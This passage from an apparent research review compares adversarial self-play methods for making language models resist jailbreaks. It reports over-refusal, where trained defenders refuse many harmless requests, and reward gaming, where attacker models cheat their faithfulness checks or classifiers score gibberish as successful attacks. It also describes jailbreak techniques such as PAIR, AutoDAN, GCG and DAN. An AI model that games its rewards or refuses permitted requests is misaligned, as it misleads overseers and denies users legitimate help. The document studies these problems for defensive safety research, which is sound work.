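The evidence for the head start is thin, though. On WildJailbreak the difference is 10.3 points, with a standard error of 10.2, calculated from the two standard deviations. Three runs with attack success rates of 22, 22 and 52 per cent would give almost the same mean and spread as the version without a head start. So most runs may not need the head start, and it may just prevent an occasional bad one. The HarmBench difference is only 2.2 points, but that is about twice its standard error of 1.1. The mean moved in the same direction on all the safety tests, but the tests all used the same three defenders, so their results aren't independent.

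The comparison also changes more than difficulty, because an attacker with a head start has had 200 extra steps of training and has learned from a different, more capable victim. Its attacks may be of a different kind, as well as having a different success rate. A cleaner test would give both attackers the same amount of training and vary only how often they beat the defender.

### A larger attacker

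Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter defender. The defender trained against the larger attacker was safer, with attack success of 4.7 rather than 8.1 per cent on HarmBench and 21.2 rather than 31.7 per cent on WildJailbreak. But it also complied with fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, 88.8 rather than 95.6 per cent.

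The table below adds d′ and c, counting resisting a harmful request as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. This mapping is approximate, because a model can fail to give a harmful answer without refusing.

| WildJailbreak | Before training | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| Benign compliance | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |
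| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.33 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Threshold for rejecting (c) | 1.74 | 0.61 | 0.21 |

Training against either attacker improved the defender's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Replacing the smaller attacker with the larger one made the defender more likely to refuse but didn't improve this ability further. Pairing HarmBench with XSTest gives similar results, with a d′ of about 3.1 after training against the smaller attacker and 3.2 after the larger.

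These figures come from one training run per attacker, so neither the gain in safety nor the loss in compliance is certain. The defender may have a lower threshold because it learned to distrust elaborate messages, which could be tested by rewriting some harmless requests in the same style. The head-start ablation can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because it reports benign compliance only on XSTest, where the difference between the two attackers was just two points.

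### When stronger attacks become narrower

AdvGRPO's defenders improved least, relative to where they began, on the DAN prompts. Training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker cut HarmBench attack success by three quarters, from 18.8 to 4.7 per cent, but cut DAN attack success only from 39.3 to 24.0 per cent. On DAN, the larger attacker helped only slightly more than the smaller one, which brought the rate down to 25.7 per cent. AdvGame, the paper's baseline method, reached 10.3 per cent.

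A likely reason is that the attacker had stopped varying its approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it settled on a few closely related framings and changed only the phrasing. Under group-relative training, once one framing works reliably, the attacker gains nothing by looking for another.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first rewarded the attacker for less predictable word choices at the start of a message. Its wording became more varied and its success rate fell from 84 to 73 per cent, but the researchers still found a narrow set of strategies when they read the attacks. The second held the unpredictability of word choices steady, and both success and variety changed little. Both remedies act on individual words, and a model can express the same strategy in many different words.

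Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with a different defender and tracked it over time. Tava measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks written for the same goal. In three runs of 24 attacker updates, variety fell by 37 to 39 per cent, while first-attempt success against the original defender rose from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent.

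In two of the runs, the variety of attacks rose well above its starting level before it narrowed, and a designer who checked after two updates would have seen no problem. The attacker's success rate would not have revealed the problem either. As the attacks became more alike, the median success rate against the defender at the same point in training rose from about 4 per cent to 40 per cent, close to the range that theory recommends.

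Some of the measured loss of variety reflects longer messages, since long attacks tend to score as more alike on this measure. When attacks of similar length are compared, the loss falls to about 30 per cent. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that variety had fallen below the chosen limit in every run, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are.

It isn't clear whether the defender's adaptation causes the narrowing, because Tava didn't train an attacker against a fixed defender for comparison. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' three attackers all trained against a fixed GPT-4.1 and still ended up with narrow strategies. The narrowing therefore probably doesn't require an adapting defender, though one might make it worse. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sets out tests for this and other causes. For example, if large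 updates cause the narrowing, halving the learning rate should prevent it.

A rising success rate can also hide a decline in the quality of the attacks. *CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. The attacker's raw success rate rose from 51 to 76 per cent, but the average rating of how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. As the defender improved, the attacker made more attempts and succeeded with weaker ones.

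Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a method that does this. Its attacker also gets a head start, and the training program keeps a running dictionary of strategies that have worked. An attack earns extra reward if it succeeds with a strategy the dictionary doesn't already cover. The extra reward keeps variety separate from difficulty, which a reward for success alone can't do.

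### Replaying past failures

A defender trained against a narrow attacker can also forget how to resist older attacks, since attacks the attacker has stopped using no longer appear in training. Cai and colleagues addressed this by mixing weaker attacks into every batch. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, instead keep a store of failures and return to them. In their method, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both roles, and a judge scores each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful goal). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's.

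The store has two parts. When the attacker earns less than 0.5, the program saves the goal it failed to achieve, and when the defender earns less than 0.5, the program saves the attack that beat it. Each saved item then gets a priority for replay:

priority = (1 − r) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the reward from the most recent attempt, n is how many times the program has replayed the item, and N is the number of items in that part of the store. The first term gives more weight to bad failures, and the second gives more weight to items replayed few times.

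With 80 items, roughly the size at which each part levels off, the second term is much the larger at first. It is 2.96 for an item that has never been replayed and 2.09 for one that has been replayed once. The first term varies far less. Only scores of 4 and 5 put an attack in the defender's part of the store, so 1 − r is either 0.75 or 1. A milder failure that has never been replayed therefore gets a priority of 3.71, ahead of the 3.09 for a complete failure that has been replayed once. As a result, the program works through the new items before severity has much effect on the order. A complete failure can outrank a milder one with one fewer replay only after the milder one has been replayed twice.

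After a replay, the judge scores the new response, and the program deletes the item if the reward is at least 0.5. This keeps the store close to what the model currently gets wrong, and most early failures disappear from it during training. But the rule can delete items too early. If each replay is a single attempt, an attack that still works 70 per cent of the time will leave the store after 3.3 replays on average, because one successful defence is enough to remove it. The program also treats a score of 3 as solved, although the paper's own tests count it as a successful attack.

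To find out how much replay contributes, Wang and colleagues trained versions without it and versions that drew saved items at random. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged here over the paper's six test attacks.

| Defender | No replay | Random replay | Replay by priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
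| Mistral 8B | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Replay lowered the average for all four models. Choosing items by priority clearly beat random choice for Qwen and Llama, but for Mistral it was slightly worse on three of the six attacks. The ablation's Vicuna results are uncertain because the paper reports 10.1 per cent for one attack there and 5.1 per cent for the same attack in its main results.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of self-play. Qwen's average attack success rate was about 78 per cent with no defence and 5.1 per cent after self-play without replay, so replay accounts for about 3 points of the total 76-point fall. Using separate models for the attacker and defender raised attack success for all four defenders, to 6.2 per cent for Qwen. This is evidence against the idea that sharing weights must make a model worse at both roles.

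The ablation doesn't measure over-resistance. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals and gives a refusal full marks, so a defender that refuses everything would earn the maximum reward. The finished Qwen model refused 25.3 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. The four other defences in the comparison led to more refusals, but the paper gives no figure for the untrained model or the versions without replay. Attack success alone can't show whether prioritised replay taught better judgement or only greater caution.

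Wang and colleagues also report that their attacker's attacks stayed varied without any reward for variety, as measured by how little wording they shared. This doesn't show that self-play avoids the collapse, because AdvGRPO's attacker scored better on the same type of measure after the first remedy but still used a narrow set of strategies.

### Following the defender's current results

Safety Self-Play looks for attacks that the defender fails to resist. The reasoning about mixed groups suggests that the defender should learn more from attacks it only sometimes fails to resist. *AgentSafeEvo* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model by weighting tasks according to how much the defender's rewards vary. It measured how often attacks succeeded and how well the model performed on ALFWorld, a set of ordinary planning tasks in a simulated household.

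| Training | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Tasks completed, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker fixed | 31.0% | 30.9% |
| Both learn, no weighting | 22.9% | 36.7% |
| Weighting for the attacker only | 14.1% | 29.1% |
| Weighting for the defender only | 15.5% | 34.3% |
| Weighting for both | 17.8% | 43.7% |

Letting the attacker learn cut attack success by 8 points, and weighting both models' updates cut it by another 5. Weighting only one model's updates cut it further but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Choosing by attack success alone would favour weighting only the attacker's updates, which produced the lowest ALFWorld score of the five setups. The full method, which weights both models' updates, helped less on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. Attack success there was 6.7 per cent after training against a fixed attacker and 6.2 per cent with the full method.

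The attacker and the defender it trained with stayed closely matched. At the end of training, the attacker succeeded 49.8 per cent of the time against that defender and 92.6 per cent of the time against the original one. An average near one half fits the theory, but it could also result from half the tasks being hopeless and half trivial.

Other work supports letting the attacker change during training. *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) reports that freezing the attacker raised attack success against the defender by 12.8 per cent. Its method keeps a memory of attacks that still work after a defender update. Most of the improvement from training the attacker and defender together came in the first two rounds.

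The order of training examples may matter even without a live attacker in training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged curriculum with standard training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Over three seeds, the curriculum reduced average attack success from 33.6 to 22.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 48.0 to 31.2 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Several test attacks adapted to each finished model, so the gain wasn't limited to a fixed list of prompts.

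### What small-model ablations can show

An ablation on a small model can show that removing a component makes a particular recipe worse, and it takes little enough compute to repeat, but few of these experiments include enough runs. If AdvGRPO's standard deviations on WildJailbreak are typical, a researcher would need about 23 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. On HarmBench, where results vary less, about six runs of each version would be enough to detect the 2.2-point difference. Both numbers are rough because they are based on standard deviations from three runs.

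AdvGRPO's results differed by up to 16.9 points between training seeds, while the attack success rates in the *AgentSafeEvo* table vary by only about 0.3 points between runs. If those runs were repeated tests of one trained model, they don't measure how much results vary from one training run to another, and the gaps between versions are less certain than they look.

Model size also limits what these experiments show. The defenders in AdvGRPO, Safety Self-Play and *AgentSafeEvo* have only 7 or 8 billion weights. A larger model might keep old defences while learning new ones, or recognise a disguised request without becoming suspicious of harmless ones. Training against the small defender raised the *AgentSafeEvo* attacker's success rate against GPT-5 from 12.3 to 22.5 per cent, which is evidence that the attacks carry over to a larger model but doesn't show whether the same curriculum would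 protect one.

None of these language-model experiments varies difficulty alone. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with images. They varied the number of extra attack steps and measured accuracy with and without an attack at each setting. A comparable experiment with language models would train defenders on attacks that succeed 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the time, keep the mix of strategies the same, and report both how often attacks succeed and how often the defenders comply with benign requests.

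## Experiments that vary the attacker's rules and honesty

An attacker's success rate depends on what counts as success, since replacing a harmful request with a different one is much easier than disguising it. Several groups have trained defenders under different rules about what counts, and some also gave the attacker its own weights.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

Self-RedTeam, a self-play method from Liu and colleagues, uses 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak's training data, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group, and the defender gets the rest unchanged. The defender therefore gets equal numbers of plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests that look suspicious.

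The model writes its reasoning and its move in separate marked blocks. Only the move reaches the opponent, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it. A classifier called WildGuard then determines whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the scores are as follows.

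| WildGuard's verdict on the request | Defender's response | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

In Self-RedTeam, a defender that answers a request for a phishing email by explaining how to spot phishing scores 0, the same as if it had needlessly refused a harmless request. Self-RedTeam thus rewards a flat refusal more than a safe and useful reply, while other methods treat the useful reply as better.

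### Paying the attacker to stay faithful

Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward adds a point to the attacker's score when the labels match and subtracts one when they differ. An attacker can still score higher by cheating. If it rewrites a harmless seed faithfully and the defender answers, its total is −1. If it turns the seed into a harmful request, its total is +1 when the defender gives a harmful answer and −3 when the defender refuses. Against a defender that rarely refuses harmless requests, cheating scores higher on average once harmful requests succeed slightly more than half the time.

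A weak defender that never learns may well be easy to beat. Liu and colleagues report that faithfulness dropped markedly, with a figure of about 60 per cent, when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. In self-play, cheating should stop working as the defender improves.

The check compares only the labels, so a rewrite that replaces one crime with another still passes. WildGuard can also mislabel a well-disguised harmful request as harmless. The attacker then loses its faithfulness point, and the defender scores 0 whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer. The reward therefore discourages the attacker from finding disguises that the classifier misses, and does little to teach the defender to refuse them.

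MAGIC, the method of Wen and colleagues, instead scores refusals by the seed's label, so a well-disguised harmful request still counts as harmful. But its reward has no term for faithfulness to the seed. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request, the reward directly trains over-resistance, because the defender scores 2 for refusing the request and 0 for answering it, again with one point for each part.

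AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues at Meta published in December 2025, comes closest to banning unfaithful attacks outright. A separate judge checks whether each rewrite is faithful to its seed. A faithful attack always ranks above an unfaithful one, and responses to unfaithful attacks don't count towards the defender's training. The rule has to be strict because AdvGame's other judges are given the seed and the response but not the attack. Without it, an attacker could turn a question about baking into one about gardening, the defender would answer the gardening question, and the judge would wrongly label the answer an evasion.

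### Training against a fixed opponent

Self-RedTeam compares an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained through self-play. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of attacks used one tactic, putting the request inside a detailed story or setting. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent, and three were about equally common: playing the request down, giving it a context, and implying the harm without stating it.

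Self-play mostly preserved variety that the attacker lost when it trained against a fixed defender. On a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning, the self-play attacker scored only 4 per cent above the untrained model but 17.8 per cent above the fixed-defender attacker.

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse with separate models. Their method penalizes the attacker when a new attack resembles earlier successes. They removed the penalty, stopped training the other models, or did both.

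| Attacker's training | Variety score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models learn, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Other models learn, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Other models fixed, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Other models fixed, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

A defender that kept learning kept attacks more varied than the penalty did. The attacker with the least varied attacks was the most successful against the weaker target but nearly useless against the stronger one, so a high success rate against one model can be a poor guide to an attacker's general ability. A learning defender isn't enough to keep attacks varied, however, because Tava's attackers became less varied while their defender adapted. Nobody has worked out which difference between the methods explains the different results.

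Liu and colleagues also trained defenders without an attacker, on the fixed set of requests. The table compares them with self-play defenders on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests and suspicious-looking harmless ones. Both groups were also trained on ordinary conversation. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, counting each request that did not produce a harmful response as a correct rejection.

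| Defender | Attack success, fixed set | Attack success, self-play | Benign compliance, fixed set | Benign compliance, self-play | d′, fixed set | d′, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 98.5% | 96.6% | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 2.24 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 2.21 | 2.31 |

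Self-play lowered attack success for every model compared with the other kind of training, but d′ hardly changed. Both kinds of training raised d′ above that of the original models, which ranged from 1.3 to 1.8. On this test, self-play seems to have made the models more willing to refuse, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That may be worthwhile, since the defenders still answered at least 93 per cent of the harmless requests. The d′ figures also depend on a small number of refused harmless prompts, and subtracting the refusal rate for harmless prompts from the rate for harmful ones would favour self-play.

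The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an attacker that learns, because the defenders trained on the fixed set apparently saw only plain requests. AdvGame includes a better control, an attacker that rewrites requests in the right format but never learns to attack more effectively. Paulus and colleagues report that a defender trained against this attacker was as useful as one whose attacker kept learning, but less safe. This supports training the attacker, at least under AdvGame's rules.

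### Attacks from outside the game

Self-RedTeam's defenders also faced three automated attack methods they hadn't trained against. PAIR revises a prompt after each reply, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts by selection and mutation, and X-Teaming spreads a harmful goal over several turns. The figures are attack success rates before and after training.

| Defender | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
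| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62% | 29.7 → 14.8% | 51.8 → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80% | 30.5 → 18.5% | 55.5 → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66% | 21.8 → 10.8% | 17.0 → 10.5% |

The X-Teaming test covered 50 harmful goals, so the 7B model's improvement from 88 to 80 per cent amounts to four goals. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so chance could easily account for it. The 14B model's 10-point gain is also uncertain, and only the 3B model clearly improved. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single message, so a defender could do well in training without learning to notice a harmful goal that emerges over several turns.

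All three sets of results compare trained defenders with the original models, so they don't show whether self-play protects against unfamiliar attacks better than training on a fixed set would.

### AdvGame's rules

AdvGame trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt, and a judge picks the better one. On harmless seeds the judge prefers the more helpful response. On harmful seeds it prefers the better deflection, meaning a reply that offers safe information on a nearby subject. (One formula in the paper prints these two preferences the other way round, but the algorithm follows the version given here.)

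The attacker's preferences are harder to design. Suppose the seed asks for a phishing email. One attack leads the defender to give advice on spotting phishing, and another leads it to produce a string of random words. The defender's judge ranks the advice higher, so reversing that ranking for the attacker makes the second attack win. Random words are also a bad answer to a harmless question, so an attack that produces them would work on every seed.

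For a harmful seed, AdvGame's attacker judge instead picks the response that complies more with the original request. Random words don't comply, so they give the attacker little or no advantage over a deflection, while an actual phishing email would beat both. For a harmless seed, the judge picks the response that deflects more.

This kind of judge only compares responses, whereas Self-RedTeam scores each one separately. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are better at comparisons, and that separate scores are easier to exploit. When they switched AdvGame to separate scores, the training curves looked better, but the finished defender did worse on tests of both safety and usefulness. The curves were misleading because they came from different judges.

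On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame's defender resisted readable attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's. PAIR, which writes readable attacks, succeeded 7.2 per cent of the time against AdvGame's main version, 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 45.0 per cent against the original model. GCG, which often adds unreadable strings to a prompt, succeeded about equally often against both trained defenders, at 25.3 and 23.4 per cent. AdvGame isn't designed to stop such strings.

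These results can't show which rule caused the difference, because AdvGame changed the attacker's reward, the judging, the learning algorithm and the sharing of weights all at once. Its runs could also use far more computing power, up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while Self-RedTeam's experiments took two to four hours on four processors of the same type.

### Separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's rewards and instructions, but froze the base model and trained one adapter for the attacker and another for the defender. Each adapter adds at most about 3 per cent to the number of weights. If sharing weights holds the attacker back, as their gradient argument suggests, an attacker with its own adapter should be stronger.

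It was stronger at both sizes the researchers report. Each attacker tried 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 counted an attempt as a success only if the response gave substantial harmful help. The researchers also ran cross-play, in which each method's attacker faces the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Target | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapter | Original model | 35% | 24% |
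| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate-adapter defender | 6% | 6% |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the cross-play results of 17 and 18 per cent against 6 per cent that the Self-RedTeam defender is markedly more permissive, but the first two rows suggest that most of this gap comes from the attackers. The separate attacker already succeeded about twice as often or more against the original model, so we would expect it to win more often in cross-play even if the two defenders were equally good. At 3B, Self-RedTeam's defender cut the separate attacker's success by about half, while the separate defender cut the Self-RedTeam attacker's by two thirds. At 7B, the cuts were a quarter and a third. The separate defenders may therefore be somewhat better. Testing each attacker against both trained defenders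 would settle the question.

Part of the difference between the 3B attackers is also that Self-RedTeam's attacker often produced an instruction such as "make the prompt more detailed" when it should have written the prompt itself. The separate attacker usually did write the prompt, and its attacks were about four times as long.

A stronger attacker did not reliably produce a better defender. At 3B, the separate adapters beat Self-RedTeam on all seven tests of harmful requests. At 7B, each method won three tests and they tied on one. At 14B, Self-RedTeam won five, including HarmBench, where attacks succeeded 5.6 per cent of the time against Self-RedTeam and 9.3 per cent of the time against the adapters.

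The experiment also changed how many of the model's weights were trained. Self-RedTeam updates all of them, while the adapters leave the original weights unchanged, which may be why the 3B model kept more of its reasoning ability. Training a single adapter for both roles would separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include this. The result is also hard to reconcile with Safety Self-Play, where using separate models for the attacker and defender made all four defenders less safe. So far, the evidence that separate weights help is stronger for attackers than for defenders.

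Adapters can also fail completely. One 7B run worked normally at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. Collapsed models typically wrote only exclamation marks. The safety tests counted 98.4 per cent of this model's HarmBench responses as successful attacks, and it answered only 3.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions. If this model also wrote only exclamation marks, the classifiers were scoring nonsense as harmful. Such a classifier would reward a zero-sum attacker for gibberish, as Paulus and colleagues fear.

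### Preparing the attacker and training the judge

Separate weights let designers prepare the attacker for its job, which is useful because models with safety training sometimes refuse to write attacks. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker based on Llama 3.1 8B refused 25 per cent of the time, while the Qwen attackers refused about 0.1 per cent of the time or less. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's higher rate to its existing caution, and the rate fell to 7 per cent when they started from a version with its refusal behaviour removed. AdvGame used such a version as the attacker for its Llama defender.

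MAGIC deals with refusals by fine-tuning the attacker before the game begins. The training examples include 8,800 disguised harmful prompts covering 20 rewriting strategies, each with a written explanation of how the disguise works, and 20,000 harmless requests. Wen and colleagues report that the attacker went on to combine strategies in ways the examples hadn't shown. In a summary for general readers, they say the defender's usefulness on harmless tasks was "largely" preserved.

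TriPlay-RL adds a third model that learns to judge the defender's responses. The defender receives −1 for a response judged unsafe, 0 for a plain refusal, and +1 for a safe reply that offers some help. Under this rule, advice on spotting phishing earns more than a refusal. Tan and colleagues also reward the attacker for keeping a request's original meaning.

The judge trains on labels chosen by a vote among several other models, so it doesn't compete in the game. Its accuracy on a test of 3,000 responses rose from 48.2 to 56.2 per cent at 4B, from 54.9 to 64.3 per cent at 8B, and from 97.0 to 98.2 per cent at 14B. The smallest judge, which also supplied the defender's reward, was still wrong on about 44 per cent of the test responses after training.

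Attack success against the 14B defender on JailBreakBench fell from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent, and the defender's scores for reasoning and following instructions stayed close to their starting level. But no experiment compares the learning judge with a fixed one, so the learning judge's contribution is unknown. TriPlay-RL also starts only from harmful requests, and the safety tests don't measure how often the defender refuses harmless ones. A reward for helpful replies should discourage blanket refusal, but it gives the defender no practice at recognising a harmless request that looks suspicious.

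### The cost in harmless requests

WildJailbreak and XSTest both measure benign compliance, but they use different kinds of harmless requests. WildJailbreak's resemble elaborate jailbreaks, while XSTest's are mostly short questions containing an alarming word, such as how to kill a Linux process. A defender can learn to refuse one kind without learning to refuse the other.

The next table shows this for Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of rewriting its prompts. Paulus and colleagues tested three versions of AdvGame, two that learn from comparisons (DPO and IPO) and one that learns from scores (GRPO).

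| Defender | Who measured it | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, WildJailbreak | Benign compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Liu and colleagues | 67.5% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 19.2% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Latent adversarial training | Liu and colleagues | 13.8% | 82.4% | 0.4% |
| Original | Paulus and colleagues | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
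| AdvGame, DPO | Paulus and colleagues | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| AdvGame, IPO | Paulus and colleagues | 6.3% | 78.8% | 89.6% |
| AdvGame, GRPO | Paulus and colleagues | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |

Latent adversarial training cut the model's compliance with XSTest's harmless questions from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. The model also resisted 99.5 per cent of the harmful questions, so its d′ on that test was about zero. Yet it answered 82 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

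AdvGame's Llama defenders show the opposite pattern. The two comparison-based versions answered more of XSTest's harmless questions than the original model did, but they refused a fifth to nearly a third of the harmless ones in WildJailbreak. Testing on XSTest alone would have shown no over-resistance. For the DPO version, d′ on WildJailbreak was 2.04 both before and after training. The drop in attack success from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent is therefore about what a change in threshold alone would produce, provided the bell-curve assumptions hold over such a large shift. The IPO version did better, with a d′ of 2.33.

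These models were more suspicious, but the DAN jailbreaks still succeeded against the DPO version 42.0 per cent of the time, down from 49.3 per cent. They succeeded against the GRPO version only 0.3 per cent of the time, but that version answered fewer than half of WildJailbreak's harmless requests.

AdvGame's results with Qwen2.5-7B are much better. The DPO version answered 94.4 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 100 per cent, while attack success fell from 69.6 to 8.5 per cent. Its d′ was 2.96, compared with 2.37 for Self-RedTeam under the same judge. AdvGame's rules therefore don't always produce the over-resistance seen in the Llama versions, although Paulus and colleagues don't establish why the two models responded so differently.

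Llama also became over-resistant in Self-RedTeam when the researchers removed the hidden reasoning. Its defender answered only 52.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, though it answered 98.5 per cent of XSTest's. With hidden reasoning, it answered 85.2 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, and adding practice on ordinary conversation raised this to 93.6 per cent. Attack success also rose across these three versions, from 2.4 to 14.0 to 21.4 per cent. The estimated d′ rose only from 2.05 to 2.13 to 2.31, so most of the recovered compliance came from a higher threshold for refusing.

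A defender can also become less useful without refusing anything. When Self-RedTeam's 14B defender trained on the game alone, its win rate against a GPT model's answers fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent, though its compliance with harmless requests stayed above 95 per cent. WildGuard checks whether an answer is harmful or a refusal, but not its quality. Adding ordinary conversation to the training raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 27.2 to 37.2 per cent.

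### When the judges differ

Comparing defenders across papers is risky because researchers get different results even for the same untrained model. Three groups tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam.

| Result for Qwen2.5-7B | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues | La Malfa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attack success, original | 86.4% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| WildJailbreak attack success, Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 41.1% | 72.6% |
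| XSTest benign compliance, original | 94.8% | 82.4% | 91.2% |
| XSTest benign compliance, Self-RedTeam | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.8% |

Compliance on XSTest's 250 harmless questions rises by three answers in the first column and one in the second, and falls by six in the third. None of these changes is good evidence that Self-RedTeam changed the model's willingness to answer. La Malfa and colleagues nevertheless call the method a "blunt instrument" and contrast it with their own 7B defender. They report that defender's compliance as 0.915 in one table and 0.884 in another, and the second figure is lower than Self-RedTeam's 0.888.

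The disagreement about attack success is more serious. Self-RedTeam lowered attack success by 37 points in the first column, 29 in the second and 17 in the third. Paulus and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether a response was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. That may explain some of the gap, but the other two groups used the same suite of safety tests and still disagree. Differences in the exact model version or in how they prompted it may account for the rest.

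Retraining adds another source of variation. When Paulus and colleagues ran the public Self-RedTeam code on Llama, the resulting model answered 72.8 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 93.6 per cent in the original paper's main results.

AdvGRPO has the same problem because it compares its own measurements with figures copied from the AdvGame paper. In AdvGRPO's tests, disguised requests from WildJailbreak succeeded against the untrained Qwen model 85.9 per cent of the time, 16 percentage points more often than in AdvGame's tests. Some of the apparent difference between the trained defenders could therefore have existed before training. A fair ranking would require giving every defender the same prompts and having one judge score all the responses.

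## Experiments in which the challenger is sometimes right

In the experiments described so far, the attacker always wants the defender to make a mistake. But people who challenge a model's answers often want it to be correct, and they are often right. Several groups have therefore trained models against challengers who sometimes argue for the truth and sometimes for a falsehood.

### Persuasion-balanced training

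Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024. They used Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than current models, but the design is still worth following closely.

Two small models discuss a trivia question. Each answers once without seeing the other's answer, because otherwise the second model tends to copy the first. They then alternate between persuading and responding. The persuader is told that its answer is right, and argues from logic, emotion or its own supposed expertise. The responder is told either to hold out or to defer. The program collects a reply for every instruction, so the conversation branches into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

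Nobody decides in advance which model will be right. Whether the persuader argues for the truth depends on whether its own answer is correct, so its false arguments are closer to mistakes than to deception.

A reply earns a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points earned further down its branch:

score of a reply = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + sum of the scores of the replies directly below it

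In the paper's example, the right answer is Shirley Bassey and one model argues for Paul McCartney. The reply "I disagree, it's definitely Shirley Bassey" is correct and leads to two more correct answers, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3. A reply that gave in would score 0, because it would be wrong and the branch would end once the models agreed. Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The same trees also include cases in which a mistaken model should accept a correction. Cases in which the model should resist were more common, so the researchers discarded some to make the numbers equal.

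As written, the formula adds up points in a way that can make training favor refusing a correct answer over accepting it. Suppose the model that said McCartney is given the right answer. If it accepts, it scores 1 and the branch ends. If it refuses, its own answer scores 0, but its opponent may then restate the right answer in two separate replies, giving the refusal a score of 2. The paper doesn't report how many training pairs this affects.

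The researchers also trained models on only one kind of example, which in effect varies how often the challenger is right. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs, on a test in which half of the challenges are right.

| Training | Challenger in training | Wrong challenges resisted | Right challenges accepted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
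| Resist only | Always wrong | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
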